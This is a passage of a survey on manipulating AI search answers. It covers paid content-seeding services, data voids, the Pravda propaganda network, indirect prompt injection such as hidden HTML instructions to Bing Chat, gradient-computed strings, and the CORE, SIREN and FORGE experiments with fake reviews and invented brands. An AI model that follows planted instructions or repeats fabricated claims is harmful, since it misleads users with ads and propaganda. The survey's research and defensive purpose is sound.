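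To see whether the results held for other topics, they invented ten more, including a soymilk shop, a toy, a bookstore and a theme park. They published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the three sites that had worked best in the first experiment. They then asked ten engines three questions about each topic every day for a week and collected 2,100 answers. Of these, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a marker. Both rates were well above those from the first experiment's full week, probably because every topic was invented and the team used only its best sites.

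Results varied widely between topics. A photography project reached eight engines, and 58.1% of the answers about it cited a post. An aroma storage box reached none, apparently because the engines misread or rewrote its name and searched for something else. The median topic reached five engines, and no topic reached all ten. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited posts on the most topics, while DeepSeek cited none. Liu and colleagues report success on nine of the ten topics, counting a topic as a success if at least one of its 210 answers cited a post or repeated a marker. With only ten topics, the 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from 59.6% to 98.2%.

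In a 15-day run with the original 27 articles, Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The team deleted all the articles after day 11. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted posts on day 15, so taking down a false article may not immediately remove it from AI answers.

### Choosing the site

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about little-visited travel destinations. The articles in each pair were matched in structure and length but made different claims. One went on a site that the engines often cited, and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in AI answers first. They then added more posts to the other sites. The most successful of these needed 20 posts before any engine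 picked one up, and a self-hosted WordPress blog with 40 posts still had no citations after a week.

Publishing more articles on a favoured site brought diminishing returns. The ten engines together produced 24 citations with one article about an invented product on Sohu and 128 with 20 articles about another product, so 20 times as many articles brought only 5.3 times as many citations. Because each article count was tested with a different product, differences between the products may explain some of the increase.

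Liu and colleagues don't claim that this method can reliably change any answer, ranking or recommendation an attacker chooses, and they did not test whether readers believed the claims. Most of their topics had few or no competing pages, so a commercial question with many competing pages might require more posts or older accounts. The exact rates may also change as the engines change.

### Data voids

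A data void is a query for which little competing content exists. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to earlier work on search engines, where unreliable pages can dominate the results if no reliable source has covered the subject. A void helps an attacker during retrieval, because the planted page has little to outrank, and during generation, because the model probably won't receive another source that contradicts it.

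The BBC reporter Thomas Germain demonstrated this in February 2026 by giving himself an invented title. As he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he published an article on his personal website about the technology journalists who were best at eating hot dogs, with results from a supposed contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then presented his invented talent as real. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed almost no searches for the topic, which made it easy to dominate.

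Germain needed only one article on a site with little traffic, whereas 40 articles on the Fudan team's WordPress blog failed. The Fudan team's travel destinations were real places that other people had written about, but no other pages competed with Germain's on the hot-dog contest. The engines may also have already indexed Germain's site.

On 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights gala used a fictional fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 to show how sellers manipulate AI recommendations. An industry insider gave the device impossible specifications and used software to generate more than ten articles about it, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). TechRepublic's *How a Fake Fitness Tracker Became an AI 'Top Pick'* reports that the material included expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback. Within days,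 two AI models ranked the tracker highly.

City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that the question in that test was a general request for smart health bracelets, so the fake product had to compete with real ones. This makes the result more worrying for shoppers than the hot-dog title. It is also weaker evidence than the Fudan experiments, because the broadcast didn't name the two models and showed a single success. It doesn't show how often the method fails, or how often a model that has retrieved fake reviews then recommends the product.

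### Paying someone else to do it

The gala mainly targeted businesses that sell this service. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, reported that one provider said it could get a client's product into the top three results on virtually any AI platform and had served more than 200 clients in a year. Some providers also offered to plant false information about a client's rivals. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported warnings from regulators and experts after the broadcast.

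These are sales claims, and researchers have traced only one purchase, a small one, from payment to AI answer. Liu and colleagues made up a scientific imaging technique called PedoSAT and bought a vendor's cheapest package for $14. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five Chinese sites, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated markers that no engine had produced before the purchase.

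This confirms that a buyer with no technical skill can get an invented claim into a live AI answer for very little money. Liu and colleagues report it as a single case and don't estimate a success rate. PedoSAT was also a data void by design, meaning that searches for it had little existing content to return, so the result is weak evidence of what $14 would achieve for a widely covered product such as headphones.

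Advertised entry prices in the Fudan team's survey of providers ranged from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China and from $29 to $2,500 a month in English-speaking markets. Estimates of the whole market are less useful. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that China's GEO market was worth $5.1 billion in 2025, up 67% in a year. Miller's *AI Manipulation* gives $1.01 billion for the whole world that year. The two estimates must define the market differently, and both include honest work.

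Governments buy similar services. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a supposed American think tank that published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days, to try to make chatbots more favourable to Israel. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, according to a researcher at the Quincy Institute. The article does not measure the site's effect on chatbots.

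### The Pravda network

Researchers have argued most about a Russian operation called the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper. In 2025 it consisted of about 150 websites that republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suspected that the network's real audience was AI models and named the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers say in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network may aim to make chatbots repeat Russian propaganda.

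NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, then tested whether chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots did so 33% of the time. UNITED24 Media reports that the audit used 15 false narratives and three styles of prompt, for 450 responses, and that seven of the chatbots cited Pravda articles directly. The prompts imitated a neutral user, a user who already believed the claim and a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of responses repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

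Alyukov and colleagues replied in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland, using four sessions of each chatbot in each country, for a total of 416 responses. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major media had debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

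All 34 citations came from NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones. The three broad questions, asked 96 times in total, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, and that the chatbots cited these sites because they found little else. Most of the false answers also can't be traced to the network through their citations, which further weakens the grooming theory. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, while Gemini gave the highest share of false answers, and only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

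They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and mixing up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as false. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with the published breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately, but outsiders can't check the coding without the prompts and answers. NewsGuard defends leading and malicious prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* as things real users type. It adds that later tests often give different results because it tests claims in the month they are spreading, before many debunkings exist.

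That last point partly agrees with the data-void explanation, since a new false story falls in a void until someone checks it. For live search, the two sides are also less opposed than they seem, because a void explains why an engine cites a planted page but not why the page is there. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids deliberately, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Yet a network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 would fill many voids without targeting them. Lawfare argues that some failures come from stories that spread through obscure outlets and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

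Tests in 2026 differed widely in how often chatbots endorsed the claims tested. When NewsGuard repeated its Pravda test in January with five narratives, chatbots presented them as true in half of cases, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA*. The British think tank Demos tested claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six of its 3,000 responses supported the claims, and another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* objected that Demos asked leading questions and had not shown that Russia designed the sites to influence AI.

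NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July test, run jointly with NewsGuard, that used 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives. Each narrative had one neutral question and one that assumed it was true. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) based its questions on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media did not.

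| Test | Claims tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda narratives, ten chatbots | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions of three kinds, four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard retest in Pplware, January 2026 | Five Pravda narratives | Half presented the claim as true |
| Demos test in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet, five models | About 17% supported the claim |
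| NPR, July 2026 | 15 narratives from three countries, six chatbots | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim clearly |
| GDI, October 2026 | Known data voids, two models | About 70% repeated the claim; 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) presented it as true |

The choice of questions probably explains much of this spread. GDI selected only voids and found the most repetition, although its 70% includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia or warned that nobody had confirmed it. NPR used current stories that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, and most chatbots found the corrections. These chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link repeated the false story. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims.

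Voids can also arise in particular languages. Journalists at France 24 asked Copilot about a false report that a Danish student had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flight school. According to Pplware, Copilot rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. NPR's test was entirely in English, so its results may understate the risk for people who search in smaller languages.

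The evidence that propagandists want to influence chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they succeed. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked documents in which a Kremlin-linked group described creating 200,000 German web pages to manipulate AI sources. But when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR tested chatbots with 30 queries, only two answers named Pravda as a source, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

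Citations to Pravda may understate its influence, because its claims can also reach a chatbot through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in notes that users attach to posts on X. GDI removed 191 suspect sites from Claude's search results. Such sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers before the removal and for one afterwards. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

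## Instructions and claims planted in a page the model reads

An engine can retrieve and cite a planted page without repeating anything distinctive from it, as Perplexity did with the Fudan team's posts about the invented engineering concept. Researchers usually run frozen-context tests to find out which wording changes an answer. Nearly all the results below come from these tests, but Yin and colleagues found that some of the same attacks rarely reach the generator in a full pipeline.

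The planted text can be an instruction, such as an order to list one product first, or a claim, such as a statement that the product won a comparison test. Early research on the generation stage focused on instructions, but claims worked far better in a 2026 experiment that compared the two.

### How data can turn into commands

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it:

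$$p(\text{answer})=\prod_{t} p\left(y_t \mid \text{operator's instructions},\ \text{sources},\ \text{question},\ y_{<t}\right)$$

Here y_t is the next token of the answer and y_{<t} are the tokens already written. Everything to the right of the bar reaches the model as one sequence of text. For example, in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2 a description of its job, followed by ten product listings and a shopper's question. Special markers set the job description apart, but the listings and the question were together in the part of the input reserved for the user, so only the wording distinguished the shopper's sentences from the sellers'.

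Training models to follow instructions may add to the problem. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* that this training can make a model sensitive to anything that resembles a user's instruction, wherever it occurs in the input.

Early research on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead leave instructions in material the model would later retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection and compared processing an untrusted page to running a stranger's code.

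"Not What You've Signed Up For" (Greshake et al., 2023) describes tests of hidden instructions on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4. A sidebar in the Edge browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers could hide instructions in the HTML comments of local files without publishing anything. One instruction made the chatbot include advertising in its answer without disclosing it. Another told it not to use The New York Times. The chatbot left the newspaper out of a news summary and searched for material against it. In one session, it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification badge as evidence that the newspaper had lost its credibility.

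Many of the instructions that Greshake and colleagues planted in pages worked as first drafted, even with spelling mistakes. Bing Chat also followed some planted instructions that its filters would have blocked if a user had typed them. Greshake and colleagues reported examples but no success rates, partly because the outcome of a long chat depends on what the user asks next. Later researchers tested attacks on product rankings because it is easy to check whether a product moved from last place to first.

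### From fixed instructions to computed ones

The easiest attack reuses one fixed instruction, like the commands Qian and colleagues used against rerankers, and requires no access to the model. Such an instruction is usually unrelated to the surrounding text, and Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* that this often makes it easy to detect.

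With access to the model's weights, an attacker can compute the text. Kumar and Lakkaraju wanted Llama-2's answer to open with the number one and the name of their product. If y₁ to y_m are the tokens of that opening and s is the planted sequence, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{s}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid \text{input}(s),\, y_{<t}\right)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and input(s) is the full input with the sequence s inside the product's listing. The sum is a loss that falls as the desired opening becomes more probable. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model would write this opening 2% of the time. The loss is then −ln 0.02, or 3.9. A sequence that raised the probability to 90% would cut it to 0.1. The formula has no term for the product's price or quality, or for whether the planted text makes sense to a reader.

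The search works much as HotFlip does for retrievers, starting from a row of asterisks.

Kumar and Lakkaraju ran the attack for 2,000 rounds on a catalogue of ten fictional coffee machines, with a shopper who asked for an affordable one. Their first target product cost $199, and Llama-2 almost never recommended it before the attack, but it ranked first after 100 rounds. In a sample answer, Llama-2 described it as "relatively inexpensive", although the catalogue included a $29 French press. The second target cost $89 and usually ranked second before the attack. It took about 1,000 rounds to reach first place.

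Both results depended on the order of the listings. When the order varied at random across 200 runs, the sequence for the $199 machine improved its rank in only about 40% of runs and made no difference in most of the others. The sequence for the $89 machine hurt its rank about as often as it helped. This would have been a serious weakness, because a seller cannot control which rivals' listings appear before its own. Kumar and Lakkaraju largely removed it by shuffling the catalogue in every round of the search for a sequence, so the sequence had to work in many orders.

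The experiment used one model, one shopping request and ten fictional products, and the resulting text was gibberish. Later methods try to make the text readable. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, for example, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) look for a sequence that raises the product's rank and reads naturally enough to escape notice.

Sequences of this kind transfer between models to some extent, unlike HotFlip's passages for retrievers. Jin and colleagues computed them on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, and tried them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. The targets were home and kitchen products that started last in a list of ten. Depending on the model, Kumar and Lakkaraju's method put the target first in 30% to 33.5% of cases, and Xing and colleagues' method did so in 41% to 48.5%.

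### Refining the text with a second language model

An attacker without access to any model's weights can have a second language model write the planted text and revise it after seeing the target model's replies. Pfrommer and colleagues developed one such method after measuring what determines a ranking when there is no attack.

Researchers collected manufacturers' web pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight brands of each, and asked several models to recommend from them. Brands with strong names may also have better pages, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo swap the product names between pages and keep the rest of the text. They then shuffled the pages and recorded the order in which products appeared in each answer. For tablets, GPT-4 Turbo ranked the page of the little-known brand CHUWI poorly under almost any name, and it ranked Samsung highly with any page except CHUWI's.

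Pfrommer and colleagues compared the three influences using F-statistics, which divide the variation between groups by the variation within them. A value near 1 means the grouping makes no difference.

- **Product name** had a strong influence on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which presumably knew the brands from training.
- **Page content** had little influence on GPT-4 Turbo and more on Llama 3 70B. Its importance also varied greatly between product categories.
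- **Position in the input** affected every model, although the prompt asked for the best products first. Products tended to rank higher when their pages came earlier. The effect was largest for Mixtral 8x22, with a median F of about 127.

The attack then tried to promote the product with the lowest average rank in each category. An attacking model wrote several candidate injections, and the experimenters put each one at the start of the product's page. They scored each injection by how early the product appeared in two answers from the target model, giving 8 points for first place and none if the answer left the product out. The search kept the best candidates and gave the attacking model their history, including the target's replies, so it could reason about improvements before writing the next batch. The search stopped early once a candidate averaged more than 7 points.

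| Model | Average gain in points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
| Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than its weaker predecessor. Ordinary page content, such as a manufacturer's sales copy, had little effect on it, but instructions injected into the same pages gained the attacker most of the available points.

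Sonar Large Online was a Perplexity model that could open web links. Pfrommer and colleagues put doctored pages on a web server, at random addresses so that the links would not affect the ranking, and repeated the injection 15 times throughout each page. They reused text written for GPT-4 Turbo, and it still achieved more than half of the possible gain. This test is closer to real use than pasting text into a prompt, but the researchers gave Sonar the links, so it did not have to find the pages.

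### Arguments and reviews

Jin and colleagues extended the idea with a method called CORE, which can work without instructions. CORE first has a language model draft an argument for the ranking the attacker wants. It adds the draft to the target's product listing, asks the model under attack for recommendations, and compares the result with the desired ranking. It then has the draft revised and repeats the test until the two rankings are similar enough or the attempts run out. One version keeps the reasoned comparison, while another rewrites it as a customer's past-tense account of buying the product and comparing it with alternatives. In a third version, CORE computes a string of 20 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, much as Kumar and Lakkaraju did.

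The test covered 15 categories of Amazon goods with 200 products each. For every product, Jin and colleagues collected the top ten results from Amazon's search and tried to make the same four commercial models rank the tenth one higher. With the best kind of text, the models ranked it first in 80.3% of cases on average, in the top three in 86.6% and in the top five in 91.4%.

The next table compares the three kinds of text. The first-place rates are for home and kitchen products and span the four models. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is. The last column gives 20 people's judgments of whether samples looked manipulated.

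| Text added to the listing | First place | Perplexity | Judged manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30–31 | 12.0% |
| Computed string | 30.5–34.0% | 1,488–1,572 | 98.5% |
| Reasoned comparison | 77.0–83.5% | 68–75 | 62.1% |
| Customer review | 78.5–83.5% | 31–33 | 18.4% |

The fake reviews, a form of false evidence, were as effective as the reasoned comparisons and much harder to spot.

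CORE also beat the older methods by a wide margin in this test, but the comparison favoured it. The older methods transferred text developed on Llama-3.1-8B to the model under attack, while CORE revised its arguments and reviews using that model's own replies. An attacker could do the same with a commercial model by paying for the queries.

The 0% starting point needs some care too. It means that the last product never came first without an attack, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. Jin and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the item in position k:

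$$\log P(\text{ranked first}) = f(\text{text}, \text{question}) - \lambda k + c$$

The function f measures how well the text suits the question, λ is the penalty for each step down the list, and c is a constant. An item in tenth place therefore needs a content score 9λ higher than that of the first item to match it. Shuffling the sources before generation would remove this penalty on average, and the unedited product would then sometimes win.

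Position still mattered when all of the top three products had doctored text. When Jin and colleagues gave each product a different kind of text, the one with a fake review won at least 71% of the time if it was listed first, but only 26.5% to 30% of the time if it was listed third and the product with a reasoned comparison was listed first.

### SIREN: claims against instructions

CORE shows that a model will accept a persuasive story, but it does not compare claims with instructions planted in the same place on the same page. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using real web pages and two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.

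The researchers started with a live question, such as a request for the five best restaurants in a city. The model searched the web through Anthropic's search tool, and the researchers saved the full text of the pages it found. They then edited only the saved copy of one page and gave the model the same pages in the same order each time, so a change in the ranking could not come from a change in the search results.

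The researchers tested two models on four questions (two about restaurants, one about hotels and one about wildlife tours), for a total of eight test cases, which they call contexts. In seven contexts, the target was a real business that the model had left out of its original list. In the eighth, the model had ranked the target third of three. The edited page was the business's own website in two contexts and an independent blog or guide in the other six.

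Caville and colleagues defined 23 techniques by where the planted text went, whether it was a claim or an instruction, and whether they encoded it. For each trial, they fixed one technique and had Sonnet 5 write the edits. A second copy of Sonnet 5 read the resulting answer, extracted the target's rank and gave feedback. Each trial ran for up to 20 attempts and stopped once the target ranked first. Every attempt began from a clean copy of the page, so failed edits did not accumulate.

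The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials (50%) across two stages. The researchers first tried all 23 techniques on both models with two questions and succeeded in 40 of 92 trials (43.5%). They then tried eight of the best-performing techniques on the other two questions and succeeded in 22 of 32 trials (68.8%). The second rate is higher at least partly because they had dropped the weaker techniques.

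With 20 attempts per trial, some targets might have reached the top by luck. To check, the researchers replayed the unedited pages 20 times in each context. The target never came first in the 160 answers. The researchers also replayed every successful edit in ten new sessions, without the history of earlier attempts.

| Model | Successful edits | First place in fresh sessions | First place in all ten |
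|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 93.6% | 33 edits |
| Sonnet 5 | 23 | 58.3% | 4 edits |
| Both | 62 | 80.5% | 37 edits |

An attacker who published the text would care how often a trial produces text that also works in a fresh session. With 62 trials per model, that rate was about 59% for Haiku (39/62 × 0.936) and about 22% for Sonnet. When an edit failed, the business most often dropped out of Sonnet's ranking altogether but usually stayed in Haiku's top three.

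To compare techniques, Caville and colleagues measured how far the target rose. If a list has L places, the target starts at rank ρ₀ and its best rank during the attack is ρ*, the normalised rank gain is

$$\text{NRG}=\frac{\rho_0-\rho^*}{L-1}$$

with values above 1 cut to 1 and values below −1 raised to −1. A business missing from the list counts as rank L + 1. In a list of five, a rise from unlisted to third place gives (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75.

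They then compared claims and instructions put in the same kind of place on the page. They used both the visible text and the hidden descriptions attached to links and images. They wrote the hidden descriptions either in plain text or in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

| Place | Type of text | Trials | Mean NRG | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
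| Visible text | Claim | 12 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Visible text | Instruction | 12 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Link or image description | Claim | 8 | 0.562 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| Link or image description | Instruction | 12 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| The same, in Base64 | Claim | 4 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, in Base64 | Instruction | 8 | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.000 |

In visible text, claims put the target first in 10 of 12 trials, and instructions did so in two. The claims took the form of invented question-and-answer entries, statements of expert opinion and ready-made ranked lists. The ranked lists put the target first in all four contexts where they were tried.

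One of the three visible instruction techniques told the model to avoid a rival, which promotes the target less directly. Its inclusion doesn't explain the gap, because removing it raises the mean for instructions only from 0.208 to 0.281, based on the published ranks.

Sonnet sometimes flagged an instruction as an injection and named the page it came from. It did not consistently flag claims such as ranked lists and question-and-answer entries, which look like ordinary web content. These claims also suit the task better, because someone who asks for the best restaurants wants the model to use rankings and expert opinions. Qian and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their test, where explicit commands succeeded almost every time on some rerankers. The models, the task and the length of the texts all differed, so the contrast doesn't show that newer models in general resist instructions.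 Caville and colleagues also wrote their instructions in the style of system messages, which may be easier to recognise than a request in ordinary prose.

### What made a claim believable

In one trial, the attacking model learned which claims would work on Sonnet. It was promoting a wildlife-tour operator missing from the original top three, and it edited only hidden link and image descriptions on the operator's own website. General praise earned the operator an honourable mention on the first attempt, but the operator dropped out again on the second. By the seventh attempt, the attacking model had detected that Sonnet justified its choices with review counts and ratings from named platforms. It invented similar figures for the operator, which rose to second place.

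On the eighth attempt, it repeated the claim across many more links, and the operator disappeared from the list. On the ninth, it went back to the more selective set of claims, and the operator reached first place.

When Sonnet ranked the operator second, it attributed the false figures to the business, with phrases such as "markets itself as", but when it ranked the operator first, it stated them as fact. The seventh and ninth attempts used essentially the same edits, so the difference between second and first place may have been chance. That would fit the low persistence of edits on Sonnet.

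Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt. In the trials with all 23 techniques, Sonnet's success rate rose from zero after one attempt to 26.1% after 20, and Haiku's rose from 13.0% to 60.9%. The study doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of trying 20 times. Either way, an attacker would need to run many queries to find effective text. The whole experiment made 4,850 calls to the models.

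A seller could practise on a copy of the search results, but the text would also need to work on models not used for practice. Caville and colleagues tested this on the question about vegan pizza, keeping the sources and edits fixed. Edits found against Haiku put the target first in 100% of Haiku's answers and 17.5% of Sonnet's. Edits found against Sonnet succeeded 83.3% of the time on Sonnet and 100% on Haiku. On the wildlife-tour question, edits found against Haiku succeeded only 22% of the time on Sonnet. Practising against the more resistant model may therefore be worth the extra effort, though only one question allowed a test in both directions.

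### How far the SIREN results reach

Trials within a context share the question, the business, the pages and the starting rank, so the 124 trials are not independent, and a single easy context can contribute many successes. In the runs with all 23 techniques, success ranged from 26% to 78% between contexts. The comparison of claims with instructions is based on only four contexts, although its direction was the same in both models wherever the text was not encoded.

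Both models came from Anthropic, whose interface let the researchers save the text of fetched pages and return it to the model as search results. They found no equivalent at OpenAI or Google. Replaying stored pages also skips any filtering that a live engine applies between the search and the generator.

The difference between Haiku and Sonnet in the table is hard to interpret because each model ran its own search, and Sonnet usually collected more pages. On the restaurant question, the doctored page was one of 28 for Sonnet and one of nine for Haiku, so Sonnet had more competing evidence. The number of sources doesn't explain the whole difference, since edits made for Haiku transferred poorly to Sonnet even when both models read identical pages. The models also ran with different settings for randomness and reasoning.

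All the claims could be false, and Caville and colleagues did not test whether true ones would work as well. If true claims do work as well, honest businesses could gain much of the same advantage by publishing specific, well-sourced figures about themselves.

### Injections on real websites

People already plant instructions on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed cases on thousands of pages and hosts, and in all three data sources they searched. Most of the injections followed a fairly small set of recurring templates, but there were also many rare variants. Reuse on this scale suggests that site owners and others copy instructions from one another and seldom optimise text for a particular model.

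Templates make injections easier for researchers and defenders to find, because they can search for the same phrases across many sites. But counting injections measures only how often people try them, and many may have no effect on current models. A survey of this kind also can't count false claims, because an invented ranking on a company's website looks like an honest one, so it would miss the kind of text that worked best on the two Claude models.

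## Fake products, forged authority and false agreement among sources

A false claim changes a model's answer only if the model treats it as good evidence, because the claim contains no instruction to follow. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied what makes a model do so in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They collected web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one paragraph for each side and answered yes or no. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

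Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either lowered the win rate or made no difference, while adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. For every model except GPT-4, paragraphs with embeddings closer to the question's won more often. Echoing the question may therefore make a page more likely to influence the generator's answer, as well as more likely to be retrieved.

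The test used five models that are now old and gave them no URLs, dates or headings, so a paragraph's publisher could not affect their answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested the effect of the source by giving 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, product or organisation. The tables disagreed on one fact, and each was attributed to an invented source. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. An attacker who can make a page look official may therefore gain an advantage that extra references alone did not provide.

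Two 2026 benchmarks, FORGE and SearchGEO, extended this work to commercial models, full sets of search results and products that don't exist. Both assume that the attacker's pages already appear in the search results. The Fudan team's experiments showed that attackers can often achieve this when a topic has few competing pages.

### FORGE: real reviews of invented brands

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) built FORGE from 225 kinds of goods and services, ranging from phones to barbecue restaurants. For each one, the researchers ran a live Chinese-language search and saved the first ten usable pages. In the top three pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one, leaving the URLs, page order and surrounding text unchanged. For example, a genuine review of a screen protector became a review of the invented brand "Langyu". Each model received all ten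 pages and a request for five recommendations.

An attack counted as a success if the final answer named the invented brand. An answer could also name the brand in a warning, so Luo and Chen checked all 1,154 successes in the main test. The brand was in the numbered list of recommendations in 99.0% of them and came first in 57%. When the models read the original pages instead, they never named an invented brand in 275 trials.

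| Model | Answers with the invented brand |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% |
| Ministral-3R | 73.8% |

Larger and more expensive models were not reliably more resistant to the attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

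The type of product mattered as much as the model. The average success rate was 81.7% for restaurants and 22.8% for phones and computers. Luo and Chen explain this by what the models already know about real brands. They asked six open-weight models for recommendations without giving them any pages, and measured how far each pair of answers A and B overlapped:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

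Two lists of five brands that share three have an overlap score of 3/7, or 0.43. Across the 15 categories, attacks succeeded less often where the models' lists overlapped more (r = −0.65).

That correlation fits the explanation, but market structure may also contribute. In the open-weight models for which Luo and Chen had data, the best single predictor of success was the number of different real brands in the search results. Ten pages about restaurants averaged 9.1 different leading brands, so most real restaurants led only one page, while the invented one led three. The average for phones and computers was 6.8. FORGE's edits therefore created false agreement as well as a false product, and the agreement stood out more in fragmented markets.

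Luo and Chen varied the number and position of the edited pages with the six open-weight models and 45 digital products. A single edited page at rank 1 succeeded in 27% of cases on each of the two most vulnerable models and in 2% to 11% on the others. At ranks 2 to 10, a single page's average success rate across the six models was 1% to 4%, although one model reached 13% at rank 3. Success ranged from 16% to 64% when the top three pages were edited and from 44% to 100% when all ten were. Digital products were the hardest to attack in the main test, so one page might succeed more often in other categories. Ordinary users can reach the first rank, since 52.4% of first-ranked pages came from forums, blogs and other sites where anyone can post.

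### Reasoning and invented praise

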